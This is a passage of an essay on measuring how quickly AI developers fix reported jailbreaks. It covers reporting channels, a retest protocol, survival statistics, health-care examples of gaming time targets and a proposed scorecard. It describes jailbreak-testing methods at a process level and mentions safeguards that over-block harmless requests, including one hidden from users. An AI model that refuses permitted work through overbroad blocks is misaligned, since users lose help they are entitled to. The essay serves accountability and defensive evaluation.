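Broad access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was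 probably less to redact. Developers will probably redact incident dates less than research secrets, because a competitor gains little from learning that an alert went unread for five days.

METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to measuring response times, though none of these programmes is mainly about them. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the existing monitors may have missed, which could give a rough miss rate for those monitors. To measure response times as well, an assessor could draw 30 incident tickets at random, use the logs to find when each problem first showed, was recognised, was contained and was fixed, and then search for incidents that never got a ticket. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded assessors, and a standard list of these dates would be easy to add.

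### Obstacles to reporting a jailbreak

An outsider who wants to measure how long a developer takes to fix a jailbreak first has to get the report to someone who will act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found this difficult even with personal contacts at the companies. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons and found no way to describe a method, confirm that a report had been received or track its progress.

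OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA", so researchers can't publish the company's replies or how long they took. Anthropic's terms prevent researchers from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

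The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by rubrics that researchers can't see. FAR.AI has far better access than most because it tests models for several developers before release. In Gleave's experience, those developers listen but dispute the severity of the problems and decide alone when to update a safeguard. A low severity grade can make a slow response to a serious jailbreak look like a reasonable response to a minor one.

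Legal risk discourages some researchers from reporting. Trying to obtain harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and companies' promises not to take legal action against good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks if their security programmes exclude them. A written record of a known danger could also help someone sue a company for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives developers a reason to leave reports unanswered, though they don't show that this is why xAI or any other developer didn't respond.

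Their essay also describes a better reporting channel, which Anthropic opened after the Fable 5 dispute for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The channel pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, but a researcher could use it today to measure how long a fix takes.

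### Timing a fix from outside

The procedure is simple enough for a small team, though it takes patience. Most of the important decisions come before the report goes out.

1. **Agree the terms.** Get written permission to test and retest, and the right to publish the dates, the severity and the success rates. The prompts and harmful answers can stay confidential. Ask for permission to notify governments and other affected developers.
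2. **Take a baseline.** Run the jailbreak, several close variants and a set of harmless requests on the same day. Record the model's exact name, the settings, the type of account and whether the test used the app or the developer interface.
3. **Grade the severity.** Two people should grade the jailbreak separately against a published scale, such as Anthropic's for cybersecurity, before they know how the company will respond.
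4. **Define "fixed".** Write down the success rates that will count, for the original and the variants, and the largest acceptable rise in refusals of harmless requests. Lodge a dated copy with someone neutral.
5. **Send the report and log every reply.** Note the time of each message, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and what it promised.
6. **Retest on a schedule.** Days 1, 3, 7 and 14 and then once a week would suit most jailbreaks. Use the same prompts and settings each time.
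7. **Continue after the fix.** Monthly retests for three more months would show whether a later update has reopened the weakness.

In an invented example, a tester makes 60 attempts with the original jailbreak, 60 with variants and 200 harmless requests on each test date. The agreed definition of "fixed" is two retests in a row that each show at most one success with the original, at most three with the variants and at most five extra refusals of harmless requests.

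| Day | Original succeeds (of 60) | Variants succeed (of 60) | Harmless requests refused (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 45 | 4 |
| 3 | 47 | 46 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 31 | 5 |
| 14 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| 21 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The company might sincerely announce a fix on day 7, when the original jailbreak's success rate had fallen from 80% to 10% but half of the variants still worked. By day 14 the original no longer worked, but the safeguard was refusing nearly five times as many harmless requests as before. The jailbreak first met the definition of fixed on day 21, and the retest on day 28 confirmed it. Because nobody tested between day 14 and day 21, the time to fix is known only to be between 14 and 21 days. Every company in a comparison needs the same retest schedule, or the one retested most often will look fastest.

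The three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* would be a poor test of whether an attack has been fixed. If a developer cut the success rate from 80% to 70%, the attack would no longer count as universal but would still work most of the time.

**Repeat sampling.** A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it a minute later, so one failed attempt proves little. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to about 5% with 60 failures and 1% with 300. Sixty attempts at one request are less informative than five attempts at each of twelve requests, because the safeguard may have been trained to block that particular request. Whoever judges the answers shouldn't know when they were collected.

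The tester should use the same field and the same route of access in every test. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to break a model for biological misuse but about ten minutes to break the same model for other kinds of harm. Switching fields between tests could therefore make it seem that a safeguard had been added or removed.

Developers can change a model or its safeguards without announcing it, so a jailbreak may stop working for reasons unrelated to the report. Users are equally safe either way, but the date it stopped working is then weak evidence of how the company handles reports. As a control, the tester can also rerun a few older, public jailbreaks of different kinds. If they all stop working on the same day as the reported one, a general update is the likely cause. The tester can also ask the company when it deployed the fix and publish that date next to the measured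 one.

Two other changes can look like a repair. The company may have restricted the tester's account, so the agreed terms should allow checks from a second account. A different model may also have answered, as when Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the log has to record which model produced each answer.

Written permission from the developer is the best legal protection, but it doesn't override criminal law or the rules of other companies whose models the tester tries. A lawyer should read the terms before the first test. The opening lines of an answer usually show whether the safeguard failed, so the tester can cap the length of answers to avoid ever obtaining a complete set of harmful instructions. The team should keep the prompts in encrypted storage that only two or three people can open, and delete harmful answers as soon as someone has graded them. It can keep the log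 of dates and scores in a separate file that is safe to share.

If the company offers only a general email address, the team's first message should ask for a secure channel and leave out the jailbreak. The team should then record two start dates, one for the first contact and one for the full report, because a company can't fix a jailbreak it hasn't seen but shouldn't benefit from taking three weeks to provide a secure channel.

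### Counting reports that are still open

Suppose a tester has reported eight jailbreaks to one developer. The developer fixed five of them, after 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 days. The other three are still open after 30, 60 and 90 days. The mean for the five closed cases is 6.2 days, and the developer could truthfully publish that figure. The mean for all eight is at least 26 days, even if the developer fixes the remaining three today, and nobody can calculate it exactly until all three are fixed.

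Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each case for as long as anyone has observed it. On every day with a fix, the analyst multiplies the share still unfixed by the fraction of open cases that survived the day:

**S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over every fix date up to t**

Here d is the number of fixes on a date, and n is the number of cases still open and under observation just before that date.

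| Day | Open before | Fixed | Share still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 37.5% |

The median is day 8, the first day on which the unfixed share falls to half or less. At day 30, 37.5% of the jailbreaks are unfixed. Together, these figures show that this developer either fixes a jailbreak within two weeks or leaves it unfixed for a month or more, a pattern not visible in the 6.2-day mean.

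With only eight cases, all of these estimates are uncertain. If these reports are a random sample of the developer's work, the true share unfixed at day 30 could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Adding just one more report, sent four days ago and still open, would move the median from 8 days to 13. That report would count among the open cases on days 2 and 3, then drop out of the calculation because its outcome is still unknown, so the unfixed share on day 8 would be 52% instead of 50%.

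The method also assumes that cases which drop out are like those that remain. If the tester gives up on reports that seem hopeless, the developer will look faster than it is. A developer may retire a model before repairing it. That ends the exposure on the hosted service but isn't a fix, so the tester should list it separately in the results.

### Why an average can hide an improvement

Software companies have long tracked their mean time to repair, and some use it to judge whether a new tool or procedure has helped. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report published by Google, Štěpán Davidovič tested whether the metric is reliable for this purpose. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) He simulated many sets of incidents for three companies and compared the mean repair time with and without an improvement that always shortened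 repairs. The mean looked worse despite the improvement in 38% of the simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, as quoted in Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*.

This happens because repair times vary enormously and a few very long ones dominate the mean. Suppose a developer fixes ten jailbreaks in 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 30 days, for a mean of 8. The next year it halves the time needed for every repair. Nine of the new jailbreaks are similar to the first nine and take half as long, but the tenth is unusually difficult and takes 60 days, when it would have taken 120 the year before. The mean rises to 8.5 days, although the developer is twice as fast.

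The median in this example falls from 5.5 days to 2.75, which is the right direction, but it won't always move the right way in small samples, as the ninth report showed. Courtney Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* uses a public database of software incidents to argue that average repair times don't represent how resilient a system is. An AI developer's average also has the problem of mixing trivial jailbreaks with dangerous ones.

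The share of cases resolved within a fixed time is easier to interpret. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of mitigating more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes, alongside a target for the mean time. For jailbreaks, the equivalent might be the share of high-severity reports fixed within 14 days. One extreme case can't distort this share, and a report still open after 14 days counts as a failure.

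Comparing companies this way still takes many cases. If one developer's true rate of fixing jailbreaks within 14 days is 60% and another's is 80%, a tester would need to send each about 80 reports to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models it tested, so a tester could find 80 individual jailbreaks in some models. But FAR.AI's toolkit built them by recombining the same components, and one retrained classifier might block dozens together. A tester should therefore count each family of related jailbreaks as one report, and 80 families is a very large number for any single team to find.

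### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

Pooling reports from many researchers would solve much of this problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks year-round from verified users and researchers. It would grade each one against a shared rubric, with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would reward the researcher from a fund that participating developers pay into. For each model, it would publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

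Simultaneous notice is the clearinghouse's most attractive feature for measurement. If one jailbreak works on three companies' models and all three hear of it at the same hour, their response times can be compared much more fairly than if each were responding to an unrelated jailbreak. A few dozen matched cases could be more informative than a hundred unmatched ones. The clearinghouse would also know about every report it forwarded, so a developer couldn't leave its open cases out of the figures.

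One difficulty is that developers would help to pay for the organisation that grades them, although this seems manageable if no single company can withdraw its money over a bad result. Another is that a central store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Figures for each model could also rest on very few reports, because companies now replace their models every few months. Publishing the number of reports and the open cases with each median would prevent the worst misreadings, and pooling reports across all of a developer's models would give steadier figures.

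Part of the system needed to measure response speed already exists. In July 2026, academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. CERT has relayed reports of flaws between researchers and software companies since 1988, so the tool gives a researcher an experienced intermediary and a dated record outside the developer's control. It doesn't grade jailbreaks or publish fix times for each model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to engage. A researcher who has received only an automatic reply from a company could still use it to get a second, independently recorded date from which to measure the company's delay.

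## How response times are gamed and how to design against it

If a clearinghouse or regulator starts publishing response times, developers will want theirs to look short. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) defines gaming as making measured performance appear better "when in fact it is not". Nobody yet ranks AI developers by speed, so they have had little to gain from gaming response times. Several existing practices would distort the figures, though companies may not have adopted them for that purpose. The best evidence of what organisations do under a serious time target comes from health care.

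### The eight-minute ambulance target

All four countries of the United Kingdom required their ambulance services to reach 75% of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes, though they set different dates for meeting this target. Only England put real pressure on services to meet it. From 2002 to 2005, England rated every ambulance trust (the public body that runs a regional service) from zero to three stars each year, and the chief executive of a zero-star trust could lose their job.

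*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three English trusts met the target in the year to March 2001, before the ratings, and 26 of 31 met it four years later. London's service rose from 40% to 75.1%, while Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland stayed below 60%. Response times for less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target in the ratings, barely improved.

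Some of the English improvement was false. Health inspectors looked at how many calls each trust had recorded at each response time. In an honest record, the numbers decline gradually, with no jump at eight minutes. In about a third of trusts, staff had "corrected" times by hand, and some of these trusts had a cluster of calls at or just under eight minutes and a sudden drop afterward. To test whether a drop was real, the inspectors fitted a trend line to the counts between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it over the next minute and compared the predicted and recorded numbers of calls. One trust had spikes at every whole minute for an innocent reason: its staff often rounded times down to the minute.

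The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had improved a trust's result by at most 6%, whereas results had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to have been real. But the estimate covers only altered times. Each trust also decided which of its calls belonged in category A, and the share varied fivefold across trusts. Bevan and Hamblin find this more troubling than the altered times, because a trust that chooses which calls to count doesn't need to falsify anything.

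The inspectors' test would work less well for AI developers. An ambulance crew can't time its arrival to the second, so a cluster of arrivals recorded at exactly eight minutes suggests that someone changed the records. But engineers can plan to release a fix on the last day of a 14-day limit, so records that show a cluster of fixes on that day may be accurate. The test also needs hundreds of cases, which a developer might have for account bans but not for serious jailbreaks.

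### Seven tactics and their counter-rules

| Tactic | Sign that betrays it | Counter-rule | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the clock late | A long gap between the sender's date and the official start | Count from first contact, using a date that someone outside the company holds | Late starts appear in published promises, but there is no known case of altered dates |
| Grading severity down | Slow cases end with lower grades than they began with | An outsider grades the case before anyone knows the outcome, and it stays in that band | Developers grade reports themselves and dispute severity, but nobody has proved deliberate downgrading |
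| Closing reports as out of scope | Many rejections, or few cases in a field where outsiders find many | Publish the number of reports received and the reason for each rejection | Documented |
| Blocking only the reported prompt | Variants still work | Retest with variants the developer hasn't seen | Only possible |
| Over-blocking everything nearby | Refusals of harmless requests jump on the day of the fix | Cap the rise in refusals and measure again a month later | Documented, but not as a way to improve a time |
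| Looking less | Outsiders find a growing share of the cases | Plant test cases and publish how much the company searched | Only possible |
| Adding easy cases | The total number of cases rises but the number of serious ones doesn't | Report by severity band and count related jailbreaks once | Only possible |

### Moving the clock

A company can make a fix look quicker by counting from the day it confirmed a report instead of the day the report arrived. Some English ambulance trusts did something similar. Bevan and Hamblin cite a 2006 audit which found that six of 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some hadn't started the clock when the emergency call came in, and others hadn't matched the switchboard's clocks to the paramedics'.

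In their commitments, AI developers openly start the clock after the first report. Anthropic promises to act once it has confirmed a jailbreak's severity, and OpenAI's 30-minute goal runs from detection. Both are useful for judging one stage of a response. They are misleading only if someone compares them with another company's time from first report.

Counting from first contact puts pressure on staff to act before they understand the problem. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that the focus on speed had led ambulance services to send several vehicles to the same incident, resulting in millions of unnecessary journeys. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later reform that gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening. A similar rule for jailbreaks would allow developers more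 time to respond to less severe ones, while still starting the clock at the report.

A company can also stop the clock too early. Beer (2022), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, described flaws affecting phones with Mali graphics processors. The supplier had fixed the flaws, but the fixes hadn't yet reached phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo or Google itself. The supplier's clock had stopped while users were still exposed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by fixing a jailbreak in its own app but not in the interface that other companies' software uses, or not in an older model that it still sells. The clock should therefore stop only when the retest passes everywhere customers can reach the model.

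### Changing which cases count

A developer with 12 high-severity reports, four of them overdue, has fixed two thirds on time. If it regrades the four overdue reports as medium, its on-time rate for high-severity reports rises to 100%. The 2006 ambulance audit found that some trusts had done something similar, changing the urgency of a call after the job was over so that it fitted the time the crew had taken.

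AI developers mostly grade reports themselves, which gives them the opportunity to grade them too low. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they also have a motive, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a top grade for someone's jailbreak would contradict that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals against a grade. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's signature, and it would have to include the overrulings in its published statistics.

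Grades sometimes need to change as staff learn more. A scorecard can allow this by keeping each case in its original band for timing and publishing the new grade next to it. If most of the downgraded cases are also slow, readers may suspect that the developer changed the grades to make its response times look better.

Ruling a report out of scope goes further, because a report that the company never accepted has no response time. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks in this way. Narrow reward programmes have a similar effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise programmes that open for only a month or two and accept only particular kinds of attack, since there is nowhere to report a jailbreak found in any other month. These rules may well have innocent origins, as companies designed many of the programmes for ordinary security problems such as data theft. But if such a company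 published its median time to fix, the figure would leave out jailbreaks, which are the reports that matter here.

Work outside a target can also suffer because staff move their effort to the work the target covers. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how eye clinics in Bristol met a waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, an estimated 25 or more patients lost their vision over two years. A developer that faced a published time limit only for cybersecurity jailbreaks might likewise delay its response to biological ones.

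### Fixes that block too little or too much

Software companies have long released fixes that stop the reported attack and little else. Stone (2022), then at Project Zero, reviewed the 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available) that had become public by mid-June 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. Stone (2023) reports in *The ups and downs of 0-days* that 17 of the 41 zero-days for the whole year were variants of previously reported flaws.

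In two of the 2022 cases, one in Windows and one in Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome browser is built, the patch blocked the path used by the demonstration attack but left the underlying fault in place, and attackers reached it by another path. Later changes can also undo a fix. Stone (2022) traces a flaw in Safari that Apple fixed in 2013, reintroduced in 2016 and fixed again in 2022, after attackers had used it. A single successful retest in 2013 would not have caught the reintroduction.

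In the study that *SoK* cites, only about 7% of software fixes were incomplete, not 40%. Attackers look for the easiest way in, so a few weak fixes can account for a large share of the attacks. A developer's few incomplete fixes may therefore matter more than its average.

Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly and fixing a flaw thoroughly "can at times be in tension". A ranking based only on time to fix would worsen that tension, since a quick weak fix can allow more misuse than a slow full one, as the earlier partial-fix calculation showed. Stone suggests that the company show its planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who can check whether it deals with the cause before the company releases it. This would help with jailbreaks too.

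No AI developer is known to have shipped a narrow block to shorten its measured response time, but the figures companies publish wouldn't show it if one had. For example, Anthropic's published success rate for Fable 5's new classifier covers only the technique that Amazon reported.

The opposite error is to block everything that resembles the jailbreak, which is quick and will pass any retest that uses only harmful prompts. Over-blocking does happen. In June 2026 Anthropic said that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, although it cited this as a sign of their strength.

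Testers can count refusals only if they can see them. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 200 randomly chosen requests would have had about a 6% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, and wouldn't have recognised it. Anthropic soon apologised and made the safeguard visible. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them, while invisible ones had let it "ship quickly with very few false positives" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company trying to shorten its time to fix would be tempted to use invisible safeguards for the same reason. A scorecard should therefore count a block as a fix only if the system tells the user about it and records a reason.

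A broad block can still be the right first step. After consulting experts, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's broad biology classifier so that it blocked many fewer harmless requests than at launch. If testers measure refusals on the day of the fix and again a month later, a developer that has narrowed its block will do better on the second measurement than one that has left it broad.

### Looking less and adding easy cases

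A company can lower its median time to detect if it stops searching its old records. No public evidence shows that a developer has cut its searches for this reason. But fear of lawsuits, which might lead a company to ignore jailbreak reports, could also discourage it from searching, and an outsider would find this very hard to prove.

Planted cases are the best protection, since a developer that looks less will miss more of them. The scorecard could also remove much of the temptation to look less by listing incidents that a developer found by searching its own old records but leaving them out of the time used for ranking. Searching then wouldn't hurt the developer's ranking, and victims would still get their warnings.

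Easy cases distort a record in the other direction. Suppose a developer fixes eight of 20 difficult jailbreaks within 14 days, or 40%. If it also logs 80 trivial ones and blocks each on the same day, the share rises to 88%, although the developer handles difficult jailbreaks no better.

The software figures in *SoK* suggest how much the mix of cases can affect fix rates. Software maintainers fixed 82 of the 87 flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep agent (94%), but only 130 of the 1,060 reports that XBOW sent in bulk (12%). The two sets differed in severity, validity and age, among other things. A reader who doesn't know which reports a maintainer received could easily mistake a favourable mix for diligence.

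### What patients gained from time targets

Evidence from English emergency departments suggests that time targets can do more good than harm, even when there is some gaming. Since 2004 their target has been to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours. A study by Mason, summarised in *Emergency department crowding*, covered 735,588 visits to 15 hospitals over four years. The share of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%, and the median stay of those admitted fell by 25 minutes. Kelman and Friedman examined all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

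Shorter waits don't prove that patients were better off, so Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tested how the four-hour target affected their care and survival. They used a method called bunching, which relies on the pile-up of departures just before the limit. They estimated what the distribution of departures would have looked like without the limit, and used this to work out the target's effect on the patients involved. The target shortened these patients' stays by 21 minutes, and doctors treated them more intensively and admitted more of them. Mortality fell by 14%. This is strong evidence that much of the pile-up reflected real changes in care, because falsified departure times alone would not have saved anyone.

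The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports one-year results from an earlier version of the same research. Affected patients' chance of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. This is a relative fall of about 3%, so the 14% figure presumably refers to a shorter period after the visit. The cost was about what the health service normally pays for a similar gain in healthy life.

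*National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*, however, cites a systematic review which found that the target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes. The two findings may be compatible, because a study would need about 140,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 8.7%. Many smaller studies would miss such a benefit even if it were real.

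New Zealand introduced a similar target in 2009, asking hospitals to deal with 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals and found gaming in all of them. If records were accurate, about 10% of the stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes would be exactly 360 minutes, the longest stay that met the target. At one hospital the share reached 24%. Staff also moved patients to short-stay units as the limit approached, which stopped the clock without finishing their care.

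The hospital with the greatest improvement, from 55.5% to 97.8%, had also added easy cases. In 2012, 24% of its patients had recorded stays of about 15 minutes or less, mostly because staff sent people referred by their family doctors straight to a short-stay unit. Tenbensel and colleagues argue that these patients should not have counted, since the emergency department never cared for them. Excluding them lowers the 97.8% only to about 97%, so they account for very little of the improvement. Moving other patients just before the limit could explain more of it.

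Gaming in the four hospitals grew over time, after they had made most of their real improvements. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute it mainly to senior managers' strategies and say the lack of independent checks made it possible. This suggests that anyone who publishes AI response times should audit them from the first year, because managers may already depend on the false figures if the first audit comes only after a scandal. Gaming can continue even after inspectors find it. They had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but up to three years later its control room was still changing times, for nearly 700 calls in all.

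Bevan and Hamblin conclude, probably rightly, that if nobody has a reason to game a measure, nobody takes it seriously. A measure that companies can't safely ignore therefore needs both consequences and good defences against gaming.

### Are policy scores any harder to game?

People who favour speed metrics can reply that a company can game a policy score just by adding text. xAI earned its high marks for risk tolerance with statements that a company could write in an afternoon without changing how it works. Publishing a false time to fix is riskier, because anyone who has the jailbreak can retry it and show that it still works.

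This is a good argument for time to fix if someone has been retesting on a schedule. A single retest in June can show that a jailbreak works then, but not whether the company fixed it in March and broke the fix in May. The argument is much weaker for time to detect and time to revoke, because no outside test can show when an employee first noticed a problem. Without an audit or planted cases, a false detection date could be harder to expose than an empty promise, since anyone can read the published promise.

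### Building the scorecard

The counter-rules lead to a scorecard in which no response time appears alone:

| Response time | Quality measures to publish with it | Tactics they counter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Share of planted cases missed, and how much the company searched | Looking less |
| Time to fix | Share of unseen variants blocked, rise in refusals of harmless requests, share of cases still open | Narrow blocks, over-blocking and abandoned reports |
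| Time to revoke | Share of banned users who return, and bans reversed on appeal | Counting easy or careless bans as successes |
| Time to disclose | Share of known victims reached, and the date of the notice that told them what to do | Early notices with nothing useful in them |

Every row needs a separate entry for each severity band, with the number of cases. If a band had no cases, its entry should be "no cases", because a blank could look like a perfect record.

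Policy evidence should have its own part of the scorecard, covering dangers and decisions that have produced no events to time, such as the theft of a model's weights, a model escaping its developer's control, or a decision to halt development. Graders could give credit for a plan only if it states who decides and what they would do, and more credit if the company has rehearsed it. Once a developer has handled real jailbreaks, its written promises about jailbreak response should get no credit in this part, because its record is better evidence.

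### Two invented developers

Alder writes excellent safety documents but is slow to fix serious problems. Birch has published almost nothing but fixes serious problems quickly. Over a year, a clearinghouse reports 40 jailbreaks, 12 high-severity and 28 low-severity, sending each one to both companies at the same time. Testers also plant 20 cases of misuse at each company.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
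|---|---|---|
| High-severity jailbreaks fixed within 14 days | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| High-severity jailbreaks still open after 90 days | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Low-severity jailbreaks fixed within 14 days | 21 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Unseen variants blocked after a fix | 97% | 88% |
| Extra refusals per 1,000 harmless requests | 2 | 9 |
| Planted misuse found within 30 days | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Grade for plans covering events that haven't happened | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

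If the clearinghouse ignored severity, Alder would appear slightly faster, with 25 of 40 jailbreaks fixed within 14 days against Birch's 24, because Alder fixes the easy ones first. Birch is far ahead on high-severity jailbreaks, and even with only 12 cases, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The difference in planted cases found is small enough to be due to chance.

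Users who want a single number can turn four of the measures into scores out of 100 and weight them according to the decision they are making. Alder's scores are 33 for fast high-severity fixes, 97 for variants blocked, 70 for detection and 85 for plans. Birch's scores, in the same order, are 83, 88, 85 and 25.

| User's decision | Weights (fixes / variants / detection / plans) | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
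| No particular decision | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 71 | 70 |
| A bank choosing a hosted assistant for its customers | 40 / 20 / 30 / 10 | 62 | 79 |
| A regulator deciding whether to allow a far more capable model | 10 / 10 / 20 / 60 | 78 | 49 |

The bank's main worry is that criminals will use a known jailbreak against its customers, so it should prefer Birch. The regulator is more concerned about an event that neither company has faced, and Birch's quick jailbreak fixes are weak evidence of how it would respond to one. Alder scores higher if plans get more than about 24% of the weight and the other three measures split the rest equally. The one-point difference under equal weights should not influence anyone, even though equal weights may look neutral.

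A weighted total also hides differences that matter to particular users. Birch blocks 88% of variants and Alder blocks 97%, so four times as many get past Birch. The total also leaves out over-blocking. A research laboratory that sends 50,000 harmless requests a month would get about 350 more refusals from Birch than from Alder, and might choose Alder for that reason alone.

Minimum standards are usually better than weights, because they prevent a high score on one measure from making up for an unacceptable result on another. The bank could require a supplier to fix at least three quarters of high-severity jailbreaks within 14 days, which would rule out Alder. The regulator could require a rehearsed plan for an escaped model, which would rule out Birch. Birch could probably write and rehearse one within a few months, so the regulator might make its approval conditional on that. Alder would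 need another year of reports to show that it had become faster.
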